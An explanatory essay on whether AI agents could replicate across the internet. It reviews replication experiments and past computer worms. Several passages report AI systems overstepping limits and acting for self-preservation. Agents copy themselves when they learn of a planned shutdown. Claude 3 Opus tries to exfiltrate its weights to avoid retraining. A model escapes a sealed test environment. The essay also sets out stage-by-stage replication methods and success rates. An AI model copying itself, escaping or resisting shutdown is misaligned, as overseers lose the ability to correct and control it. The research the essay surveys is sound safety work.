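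Defensive AI will help some machines much more than others. A company with a security team can install a fix within hours. The makers of cheap television boxes rarely send out updates, so defenders who find flaws in a box may be unable to fix them without its owner's help. Copies might also adapt to defences, and InternetUA reports that the researchers expect AI botnets to learn to do so. This suggests that defenders could drive a population out of well-run networks fairly quickly, but that it could survive for years on neglected devices.

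Greg Notch, chief technology officer at the security company Expel, calls a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complains that people who predict one do not show how it would get from concept to reality. Amodei gave few specifics, and according to Sabin the warning appeared to extrapolate from the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face during a test with their safety classifiers switched off. Others interviewed for the same article think large-scale harm requires much less than a takeover. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, said agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, said thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Neither claim requires the population to keep growing, so both can be true even if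 Notch is right about a swarm that spreads without limit.

### Why METR gave the threat a lower priority

METR, which had introduced tests for autonomous replication, looked for decisive barriers to a large rogue AI population and found none. It still gave the threat lower priority when choosing the capability threshold for its own evaluations.

These two judgements are compatible. A threshold is supposed to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A model could be able to keep copies of itself running on scattered machines and still be unable to do catastrophic harm with them. The population would control a small share of the world's computing power, and chip makers and data centres could tighten access further once they knew about it. To do great damage, the copies would need other abilities, such as improving themselves or carrying out major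 cyberattacks. An evaluator with limited time might do better to test for those abilities directly.

METR's later work has concentrated on dangers closer to the developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on the risk of losing control of frontier AI, on AI systems that automate AI research, and on how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour. In 2026 METR examined whether AI agents could start "rogue deployments", meaning unauthorised copies running inside an AI company. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives a simple motive for starting them, which is that training rewards models for solving problems very aggressively, and more computing power helps them do so. An agent with access to even a small part of a large AI company's computers could have far more computing power than two million television boxes, which together equal 40 chips.

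Replication is also arguably worth keeping as a threshold. A model that clearly cannot survive on its own is unlikely to be directly dangerous in most other ways, so testing for replication is a convenient way to rule out many threats at once. Once a model can survive on its own, even a moderate ability to improve itself becomes much more worrying, and an evaluator would struggle to rule out the many ways it could improve. A rogue population could also matter more if AI companies agreed to slow down, since the agreement would not bind the copies.

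Even without a barrier that would stop replication by itself, several partial barriers could contain the population, because their effects multiply. In the earlier example, in which half of the copies survived for ten days, R was about 3.3. Three independent obstacles that each cut R by a third would bring it down to 0.99, and the population would slowly die out. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger when it combines several objections than when it relies on one. But all the obstacles would have to hold at once, since a population that got past just one of them would have an R of about 1.5 and would keep growing.

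### People who release worms on purpose

Some of the concern about AI and worms is more about people using AI to build worms than about AI that escapes. A person who wants to release a worm already has a motive, chooses the targets and can pay for the preparation. The AI only has to help with whatever the person finds too difficult. Sabin mentions that researchers at the security company Calif recently used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything.

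The most detailed attempt to estimate this danger is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation. Halstead and Righetti study worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, and use two worms from 2017 as models: WannaCry, which they estimate caused about $1 billion in damage, and NotPetya, which they estimate caused about $10 billion. They argue that the main bottleneck for such a worm is an "elite exploit", a way to break into widely used software remotely, gain extensive control and spread without any action by the user. Both 2017 worms appeared within two months of a leak of such exploits from the US National Security Agency, which suggests that the rest of the work of building a worm is comparatively easy.

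Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave. Respondents read an early version of the report, then estimated the risk in two scenarios. In the first, AI improved no further. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 found that frontier models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. By default, respondents assumed that the models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

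In the second scenario, the median estimated probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high. Median expected damages for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The paper's risk model, which counts only the first major attack, gave an increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

These estimates apply only if hackers gain the ability, and they don't cover how likely that is. The sample was small, and respondents had read Halstead and Righetti's analysis first, so their broad agreement with it is weaker support than independent agreement would be. Respondents also disagreed widely about how willing states are to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level hackers are. Halstead and Righetti recommend treating the numbers only as order-of-magnitude guides.

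The condition may be met sooner than respondents thought. The median expert expected AI to provide this much help by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was dramatically better than earlier models at developing exploits, and the authors now consider the forecasts conservative. They did not think the condition had been met when they wrote, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

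The study is not direct evidence of how far a population of AI agents would spread, because its worms are ordinary programs that people build with AI's help. Such worms may be the more immediate danger, however, because they don't have to carry a model, find a machine powerful enough to run one, or earn money for computing power. Most of the arguments that AI replicators would stay few or contained therefore don't apply to them.

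Respondents also assessed two ways to reduce the risk: keeping the models proprietary and behind safeguards, and giving trusted defenders unrestricted access four months before an open release. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected either measure to help but disagreed about how much. Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough, and some argued that an eventual open release would undo much of the benefit.

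## Can current AI systems complete the copying cycle?

Current AI agents can complete the copying cycle in a laboratory, on machines with weak defences or none. In the most complete published run, an agent broke into a machine and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to another machine, and so on for three generations. Nobody appears to have published a test in which copies had to last for weeks while defenders tried to remove them.

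### The first tests

The first reported successes came from Fudan University in Shanghai in December 2024. Researchers there told two agents to replicate themselves. The agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a running copy in 50% of trials, and the one using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90%. Both are open-weight models that were weaker than the best models of the time. A forum post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, pointed out statistical gaps in the study.

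Pan, Dai and colleagues ran a larger test at the same university, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They built 32 agents, each on a different model, and gave each one ten attempts to make a running copy of itself in a container, a sealed-off environment that behaves much like a separate computer. The agents received login details but no instructions on how to copy themselves. Small models had 40 minutes and large ones had two hours. An attempt succeeded if the copy's model and agent software were both running at the end and the copy answered a greeting.

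Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The best two each succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and an agent whose model has 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three. One success is enough to show that a model can do the task, but ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since seven successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 90%. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark also tended to copy themselves more often (the correlation was 0.69), which suggests that copying depends on ordinary skills that developers could not easily leave out of a model.

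Replicating in the real world would be much harder than in this experiment. The new container ran on the same physical server as the old one, with a data-centre processor reserved for it, and the agent could read its own model files from a folder. The researchers did leave the agents some problems to solve, such as necessary software missing from the installation list. They counted a copy as a success if it responded, without requiring it to copy itself in turn. They argued that it could do so because it was the same system.

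A common objection to such results is that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without AI. Pan and colleagues list five steps a person would take to copy one of their agents, and a programmer could turn that list into a short script. The agents, however, worked out the steps themselves and corrected their mistakes. This ability adds little when the new machine is nearly identical to the old one, but it could matter a great deal on a machine no programmer had planned for. Some agents still succeeded in further trials with missing software, a restricted network and too little disk space.

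The Fudan results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models and found they could do only a few of the key self-replication tasks. Pan and colleagues at Fudan think those tests did not bring out the models' full abilities. The tasks also differed. DeepMind's tests involved starting a machine on Google's cloud platform, while the Fudan researchers built a simplified imitation of that service on their own network.

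RepliBench, published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025, tested seven frontier models on 201 tasks across the institute's four areas of ability. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by finding their way around the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and to keep their access. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. However, a task counted as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would score about 50%.

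The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. This is compatible with the Fudan result, because the Fudan researchers asked whether an agent could copy itself to a machine it had been given, while the institute also considered how an agent would get and keep a machine.

### Copying that nobody asked for

In the main Fudan test, the agents copied themselves because researchers told them to, but an escape would require an agent to do so without being told.

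*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested 21 models for this behaviour. The agents did realistic jobs, such as keeping a service running as demand rose and fell, and could start more copies of themselves on a cluster of machines. Since the job could require some copying, the researchers counted only the copies beyond what it needed. They measured how often an agent made too many copies (the "overuse rate") and how many extra copies it made (the "aggregate overuse count"). Under pressure, more than half of the models exceeded the researchers' safety threshold on an overall risk score.

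An agent that starts five copies when three would be enough may have misjudged the demand. Nor has it escaped, because it had permission to use the cluster. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's 2026 update, also covers agents that are threatened with termination. If an agent makes extra copies under that threat, it is less likely to have just misjudged the workload.

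Other researchers have seen models try to copy themselves to avoid being changed or replaced. Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task and let them discover that people intended to shut them down, and in some cases the agents copied themselves first. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the Palisade study, cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Researchers designed each of these situations to provoke the behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. The experiments show that an agent can have a motive to copy itself, but not how often one would arise in ordinary use.

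Agents competing with one another deployed self-replicating malware in an August 2026 Anthropic study. In its 2026 work on rogue deployments, METR found it plausible that agents inside AI companies could start small unauthorised deployments.

### Breaking in, copying and copying again

In the Fudan tests, the agents already had permission to use the new machine. In May 2026, Palisade tested agents without this permission, telling them to break into a particular machine and set up a working copy of a model there. It ran the experiment more than 1,000 times with different models, targets and prompt wordings.

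The targets were easy. Each had one simple, deliberate flaw, no intrusion detection or other defences, and a processor powerful enough to run the model. Each also stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers gave the agents the target's address but left them to find the flaw and decide how to install the copy.

Results for the separate stages show where the rise in Claude's success rate, from 6% to 81%, came from.

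| Model | Took full control of the target | Moved the model's weights there | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |

All three models broke in almost every time, so the whole gain came from moving and starting the model. The gain is too large to be chance, because with 36 runs each, the true rate is plausibly no higher than 18% for Opus 4 and no lower than 65% for Opus 4.6. The targets were too easy to show whether Claude became better at breaking in. On well-defended machines, breaking in might become the hardest stage again. Palisade's paper mentions an incident in which Claude Mythos found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped from a sealed test environment. That was harder than breaking into Palisade's targets, but Mythos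 did not move any model weights.

The 81% also applies to only the first generation. Claude could not copy its own weights, which are on Anthropic's servers, so it installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. When that model tried the same task, it produced a working copy in 19% of runs. The later agents in a lineage founded by Claude would therefore be much less capable than Claude.

These percentages exclude runs where the model refused to take part. Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate from 19% to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B and from 33% to 15% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Palisade found that refusals depended on how the researchers described the task. Refusals offer even less protection with an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

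To test later generations, Palisade saved the state of machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed copies of itself, then started each copy and gave it a new target. The success rate was 9% in the second round and 6% in the third. Each round used different targets, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse. Palisade concluded that they mostly kept their abilities. In a stricter version of the test, each copy had to launch its successor without help from the researchers' software. This worked in two of 32 runs for Qwen3.5-122B and in one of 16 for a smaller model.

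A success rate of 6% would slow growth but not rule it out. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce another copy. If each attempt took an hour, the reproduction number, R, would be above 1 as long as copies lasted more than 17 hours on average. This assumes a plentiful supply of equally vulnerable machines with powerful processors.

In the clearest demonstration, Palisade tested Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on four rented machines across four countries. The researchers gave the agent one instruction at the start and did not intervene again. It broke into the second machine, installed its own weights and software, and started a copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the last one was ready to continue when the researchers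 stopped the test. Each copy ran its model on its own machine, so the system successfully replicated by copying its weights for three generations.

The copies formed a chain rather than a growing population. The researchers had set up the machines in a line, so each copy had one target and made one successor. For the population to grow, copies would have to make more than one successor each on average, and some would have to look for machines that others had not taken.

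In June 2026, the Toronto group and its collaborators tested their worm, which also used an open-weight model, on an isolated network of 33 machines. Import AI credits the result to open-weight models combined with "a well-designed harness", the software that surrounds a model and lets it act, so the result depended on human engineering as well as the model's ability. Palisade used general-purpose software and thinks a better harness would have raised its success rates. Neither group tested how long copies would survive on a network whose owners were trying to remove them.

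Several outside experts told Live Science that Palisade's results made them worry more about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about an AI getting out of control. The tests partly support this view, since the agents attacked because people told them to. But a criminal who released a replicator could still lose control of it.

### Household devices

Palisade's agents needed machines with data-centre processors, which few machines on the internet have. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether a replicator could work on much cheaper hardware. Their Anthropic study used several experiments, each testing a different part of the problem.

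According to 量子位, the researchers in the experiment with 15 television boxes split the model and installed the pieces themselves. No AI system set up the boxes or spread from one to another.

Qwen3.5-9B was the small model that succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. It had to install an eight-billion-parameter model on machines that included a Mac, a small Nvidia circuit board and a computer with a gaming graphics card. This is hard for anyone who tries to run a model at home, because each type of machine needs different software and produces different errors.

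Notes that agents left for their successors cut the failure rate on the set-up task from 55% to as little as 16%, with no change to the model. Tests in which every agent starts without such notes could therefore underestimate what a lineage can do. The notes might help less if each generation met a new type of device.

The experiment closest to a full copying cycle used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each set up to imitate an Android device. The researchers put a worm on one device and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and start a working model on each. The Dispute Index reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

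Two things made this much easier than an attack on real devices. Every device had an open port that required no login, so the worm did not have to break in. GLM-5.2, which directed the spread, also ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small for it. The devices received a different working model. Switching off the server would have cut the worm off from the only model in the test that could complete the cycle.

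### What the critics objected to

The software executive Gregory Kurtzer wrote that the Anthropic experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. As Nolan reports, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, and that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread and deliberately left the devices open. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections, as did Brandon Vigliarolo in The Register, under a headline accusing Anthropic of conjuring up a threat that does not exist yet.

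The objection about hacking is correct, and Zhou and Freeman had already conceded it by reporting the open port and calling their result an upper bound on real-world success. Other experiments partly address the objection, since Palisade's agents did break into machines, but those machines had powerful processors and flaws that the researchers had planted. Nobody appears to have shown an agent breaking into a range of real household devices and installing a copy of itself on each.

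Kurtzer is also right that the agents did not decide to spread. The experiment tested ability, so the agents had to be told what to do. Their lack of initiative matters for estimating how often an AI would escape on its own. It matters much less if a person releases the replicator, because that person can give the same instruction.

The objection about self-replication is the hardest for Anthropic to answer. On a strict definition, a weight-copying replicator has to install the model that does the copying, and GLM-5.2 did not. Zhou and Freeman disclosed that it ran on a separate server, but the limitation remains. Their title, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describes a possibility they inferred from several partial results. They say in the paper that a full rogue replicator does not exist yet, which is close to The Register's headline.

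The criticism therefore weakens the claim that replication on household devices is already possible. It does less to weaken the narrower finding that an open-weight model can coordinate every stage of spreading across a simple network. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds, and it can be useful as one even if no threshold has been crossed yet.

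### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic projected that, if past trends continued, a small model with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's ability to replicate by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman called this a rough estimate and thought that small replicators that copy their own weights might be possible soon afterwards.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a result in which such a model completed Anthropic's eight-device test, so the forecast remains unconfirmed with less than four weeks left. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because few groups run such tests and they may take months to publish.

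Palisade's results from May make the forecast more plausible. Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the 30-billion-parameter limit, had already completed the whole cycle with its own weights in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. Anthropic found that small models fail when they have to combine the steps, but it tested them under different conditions. Its worm had to find the other devices and get a model running on hardware with very little memory. Palisade's agent worked on a standard server with ample memory and knew which machine to attack. It could also hand the installation to a second agent, so that neither ran out of room for the text of its work. Small models can therefore already replicate between powerful servers under easy conditions, and the forecast is about whether they can also do so across cheap devices.

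Palisade also compared two models with the same number of parameters from successive generations. Qwen3.5-35B took full control of the target in 36% of its runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, took full control in 81% and produced a working copy in 13% (four of 31 runs). The newer model is clearly better at breaking in, but its improvement in copying is less certain, because if the two models were equally good at copying, all four successes would still have come from the newer one about 9% of the time.

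If a small model does match GLM-5.2, it can direct a worm across open devices on a test network. To spread without a server, it would also have to run on those devices while directing the worm. A 26-billion-parameter model needed 15 television boxes to run, so a replicator of that size would have to capture a group of boxes and make them work together before it had one new copy. Zhou and Freeman did not test whether a model could do this. A capable model small enough for one box would not need a group, but Anthropic's boxes had only 4 gigabytes of memory each, too little for even a nine-billion-parameter model unless it was heavily compressed.

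### Which stages have been shown

These experiments measure parts of the copying rate, but none measures the removal rate under realistic conditions, so they can't be used to estimate R outside the laboratory. To estimate R, researchers would have to let copies run on a closed network for days or weeks while a security team hunted for them, then compare how many successors each copy made with how long it lasted. RepliBench's tasks on keeping access to a machine come closest to this, but they test that ability in isolation, and models struggled with them in 2025.

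The table lists the most advanced public result for each stage. Different models achieved these results in different tests, so no single system has done everything in the second column.

| Stage | Shown so far | Help the agent had | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding machines | GLM-5.2 found all the other devices on a network of eight in four of five trials (Zhou and Freeman) | A small closed network, with every device open | Finding suitable machines across the internet |
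| Getting in | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 took control of the target in every run they did not refuse (Palisade) | A known address, one easy flaw and no defences | Breaking into a defended machine and then installing a copy there |
| Moving the weights | Claude Opus 4.6 moved an open-weight model in 97% of runs (Palisade) | Model files ready on the starting machine | Stealing a closed model's weights from its developer and running them elsewhere |
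| Starting the model | A nine-billion-parameter model succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware (Zhou and Freeman) | No need to find the machines or spread from them | A model installing itself on cheap devices and directing further copying from there |
| Copying again | Qwen3.6-27B made three generations of copies, each running its own model (Palisade) | Machines in a prepared line, each with a powerful processor | A lineage that branches and keeps growing |
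| Paying for computing power | Models did well on separate tasks that involved obtaining it (AI Security Institute) | Test tasks that covered one step at a time | Copies that earn enough to pay for themselves and their successors |
| Lasting survival against active defenders | No public demonstration | Not applicable | Copies that survive for weeks, and replace their losses, while defenders look for them |

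## What earlier self-replicating programs did, and what stopped them

Nobody has measured how long AI copies would last against people trying to remove them, but people have been removing computer worms since the 1980s. Worms spread between computers without human action, as self-replicating AI would, and several large outbreaks are well documented. Researchers monitor large blocks of unused internet addresses, which receive almost no legitimate traffic. A worm that tries addresses at random repeatedly contacts these blocks, so researchers can estimate how many machines it has infected and how fast it is spreading.

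### Two worms that got away from their makers

Around 1980, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center wrote the first programs called worms, which were meant to use idle computers at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how each worm ran in segments on several machines. The segments stayed in contact, and if one disappeared, the others found an idle machine and started a replacement. A worm could not take over a busy machine, because a machine had to accept a request to restart before it would load the program.

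One night the researchers left a small worm running. By morning dozens of machines had crashed, and whenever someone restarted one, the worm loaded itself and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines and kept trying and failing to start new segments. Nobody knew which machines still held a running segment, and some were behind locked doors. But the researchers had vaguely worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They sent a special message over the network, and every segment stopped. By then, about 100 machines around the building had crashed.

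Worms could also grow by mistake when the network split in two. Each half of a worm then replaced the segments it had lost contact with, so there were two worms when the connection came back. The researchers wrote a "worm watcher" that logged changes in the segments and could shrink or stop a worm that grew past set limits. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month. But the conditions were very favourable for control, because one organisation owned all the machines and the fault that broke the worm's copying had left its response to the stop message intact.

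Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had no such message ready when he released a worm onto the internet at 18:00 on 2 November 1988. His program usually checked whether a machine already held a copy, but one time in seven it installed another regardless. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 found that he had underestimated how often copies would revisit the same machine. Duplicates accumulated until the machines could do nothing but run them, which made the worm impossible to overlook without extending its reach. In a 2001 NANOG discussion among network operators, *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, one contributor recalled an estimate that Morris's worm had infected 10% of the computers then on the internet.

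*Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, gives the time of the first public warning as 00:34, about six and a half hours after the worm's release. Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted it, with advice on stopping the worm, after Morris had asked for help. Unlike the stop message at Xerox, which had gone straight to the copies of the program, Sudduth's warning had to reach people over the network the worm had clogged, and it reached most of them too late. Administrators disconnected their machines, universities shared fixes, and the outbreak was largely over within days.

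### Growth in hours, then in seconds

Code Red, a worm that used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, appeared on 12 July 2001, after Microsoft had published a fix on 26 June. It spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses and mostly reached machines that other copies had already tried. A week later someone released an otherwise identical version in which each copy tried different addresses. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, at a peak rate of 2,000 a minute. An estimate of R based on the original version would have been far too low for the new one.

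Some of the same researchers later put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, although the curve that Moore and colleagues fitted in their original study implies about 26. At 37 minutes, one copy becomes 359,000 in a little over 11 hours. Growth was already slowing as uninfected machines became scarce, and it stopped at midnight because the worm's author had programmed it to switch from spreading to attacking the White House website on the 20th of the month. The attack failed because, according to SpaceDaily, the site's webmaster changed its numeric address and the worm kept sending traffic to the old one.

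The program was due to start spreading again on 1 August. In the NANOG discussion, a network operator predicted 100,000 to 300,000 infected machines within a few hours, and by the end of that day there were about 275,000. Owners had nearly two weeks' notice and heavy news coverage, yet in the last week of July the number of patched machines rose by only 1.5% a day. Many more owners responded once the second outbreak began, which raised the patched share from 32% to 64%. The response also varied by country. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the affected machines in the United Kingdom and 13% of those in China.

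Patching on this scale could lower the worm's carrying capacity before an outbreak, and Moore and colleagues think this is why the August outbreak was smaller. Patching could do very little during an outbreak. Restarting a machine removed Code Red, but the worm was so widespread on 19 July that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the fix.

Slammer, a worm released on 25 January 2003, initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). At that rate, one copy becomes 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer article by the same team, explains that the program was only 376 bytes long and could send itself out without waiting for replies, so its speed depended on the infected machines' internet connections. After about three minutes, the copies were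 competing for bandwidth and growth slowed. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. Researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour and thought the true number was higher.

Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic knocked out cash machines and terminals at an emergency call centre, and led to cancelled flights. Administrators reacted quickly by normal standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. This relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Blocking was unusually easy because Slammer's traffic was simple to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues argue that if the worm's traffic had looked like ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the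 worm.

### Conficker, contained but never removed

On 21 November 2008, the number of internet addresses trying to reach one large block of unused addresses rose from a few thousand an hour to 114,911 by early evening, then levelled off temporarily. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) attributes the jump to Conficker, a worm that spread through a Windows flaw Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier. A second version, released on 29 December, could also spread by USB stick and through shared folders with weak passwords, so it could infect machines that the original could not reach.

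Conficker eventually infected millions of machines, though nobody knows how many. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), an after-action report for the US Department of Homeland Security, says that one year after the outbreak, between five and 13 million machines were infected. It also cites a peak estimate of 15 million, which other researchers thought too high.

Each infected machine tried a new list of 250 web addresses every day, looking for instructions from the worm's author. Researchers worked out how the program generated the addresses. In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that run internet addresses formed a working group to register or block them all before the author could use them. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 countries' domains, and that let infected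 machines pass updates directly to each other. The group had less than three weeks to get all those countries to cooperate, and largely managed it, but a few slips let the author move nearly a million machines to the new version. In April some of the machines began showing their owners advertisements for fake antivirus software.

Members of the group told the Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the botnet, and their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured that failure using nearly six years of records from the seized addresses. Nearly a million machines were still infected by then, long after the attackers had abandoned Conficker. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, a net loss of about 0.13% a day. That is far below the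 18% a day that internet providers achieved by quarantining Mirai infections, and close to the 0.09% a day in the earlier example of television boxes that nobody cleans.

Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no visible effect on how quickly Conficker infections disappeared. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP machines. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet without a controller wasn't worth contacting customers about, so the result doesn't prove that organised clean-up fails against a threat people are worried about. In Germany, most of the response to Conficker came before the national centre opened.

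Old worms have lasted longest in industrial networks. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes a Conficker infection at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany in 2016, eight years after the worm's release. In *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (2026), Carhart and Hoff report that Conficker was still spreading in industrial networks this year. Factories and refineries keep control computers for decades, often cannot update them without the manufacturer's approval, and may be able to stop them only once or twice a year. A single contractor's USB stick can reinfect a network that has just been cleaned, and Carhart and Hoff warn that a careless clean-up can be more dangerous than the worm. In a blog post about the paper, *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), Carhart says that finding between 10 and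 70 different worms in one company's systems isn't uncommon. Carhart and Hoff work for Dragos, which sells help with such infections, and the companies that call it in are probably in worse shape than most.

### WannaCry's accidental kill switch

WannaCry began spreading at about 08:00 UTC on 12 May 2017, encrypting files and demanding payment. Europol's early estimate was more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who blogged as MalwareTech, ran a sample, saw it try to contact a web address that nobody owned, and registered the address. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he explains that he routinely registered such addresses to count infections and sometimes to take control of a botnet, and had registered several thousand in the previous year.

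This time the registration stopped the worm. Each new copy of WannaCry tried to contact the address before doing anything else, and shut down if it got an answer. Hutchins didn't know this, and a colleague at first told him that registering the address had set off the encryption. He found out that the opposite was true by testing the program with and without the connection. According to Halstead and Righetti, the worm was halted seven hours after its release.

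It is still unclear why the check was there. Hutchins thinks it was a botched attempt to frustrate analysis. Researchers often run malware in a closed test system that answers every request, so a reply from an address that doesn't exist would show that the program was in such a system. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) gives this theory and another, that the worm's creators wanted a way to stop it if it got out of hand. It also points out that security researchers register suspicious addresses so often that somebody was bound to register this one. The stop was therefore less of a fluke than it looks, though the defenders were lucky that the check existed.

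The kill switch had obvious limits. Hutchins warned at once that anyone could release a version that spread without checking for the address. Within three days a version with a different address was circulating, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes how the company registered that one too. Copies also need an internet connection to reach the address, so isolation, which usually protects a network, disables the kill switch. Carhart and Hoff still find WannaCry spreading in isolated industrial networks for this reason.

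Halstead and Righetti estimate that modest changes to WannaCry or NotPetya could have raised the damage to around $100 billion. NotPetya's developers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm around the world.

### Household devices, and a worm against a worm

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, spread among cameras, home routers and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that the number of infected devices doubled every 75 minutes at first, reached about 65,000 in 20 hours and later peaked at around 600,000. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but a device with the same password could be infected again within minutes. Mirai's creators published its code in autumn 2016, and rival versions began competing for the same devices. Three of the people behind Mirai pleaded guilty in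 the US in 2017, but the code was already public, and criminals still use versions of it.

Kimwolf, the botnet of more than two million television boxes, shows that the supply of badly protected devices has grown since then. It depended more on its operators than a classic worm does. They reached the boxes largely through companies that rent out access to home internet connections. When those companies began to close that route, the botnet shrank, even though the boxes were no safer. Network companies also blocked its control servers, but the operators set up new ones.

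In August 2003, about a week after the Blaster worm began spreading quickly among Windows machines, an unknown author released another worm, Welchia, to remove it. Welchia got into the same machines, deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's fix and restarted the computer. Its author had programmed it to remove itself at the start of 2004. Welchia repaired some machines, but its search for more produced so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in systems. In September it put the State Department's visa-checking system out of action for several hours.

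Welchia is the nearest precedent for Import AI's suggestion of releasing AI agents as "white blood cells" against rogue ones. Its author apparently meant well and even set an end date. The harm came from the copying itself, which burdened networks whose owners had not agreed to it and could not turn it off. A defensive agent that worked only on machines whose owners had agreed to it would avoid most of this harm, but would also miss the neglected machines where infections last longest.

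### The cases compared

| Program and release | Speed of spread | Largest size | What ended the growth | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox worm, about 1980 | Overnight | About 100 machines crashed | A stop message prepared in advance | Machines to restart by hand |
| Morris worm, November 1988 | Hours | Roughly 10% of the internet | Disconnection and clean-up over several days | No known lasting population |
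| Code Red, July 2001 | Doubled every 37 minutes | 359,000 | Too few vulnerable machines, then a built-in date | Enough for a second outbreak of 275,000 |
| Slammer, January 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | Too little bandwidth and too few vulnerable machines | Scattered infections for years |
| Welchia, August 2003 | Days | No reliable count | Patching, then a built-in end date | Little after the end date |
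| Conficker, November 2008 | Over 100,000 addresses in its first day | 5 to 15 million | Too few vulnerable machines | Nearly a million after six years, and still spreading in industry in 2026 |
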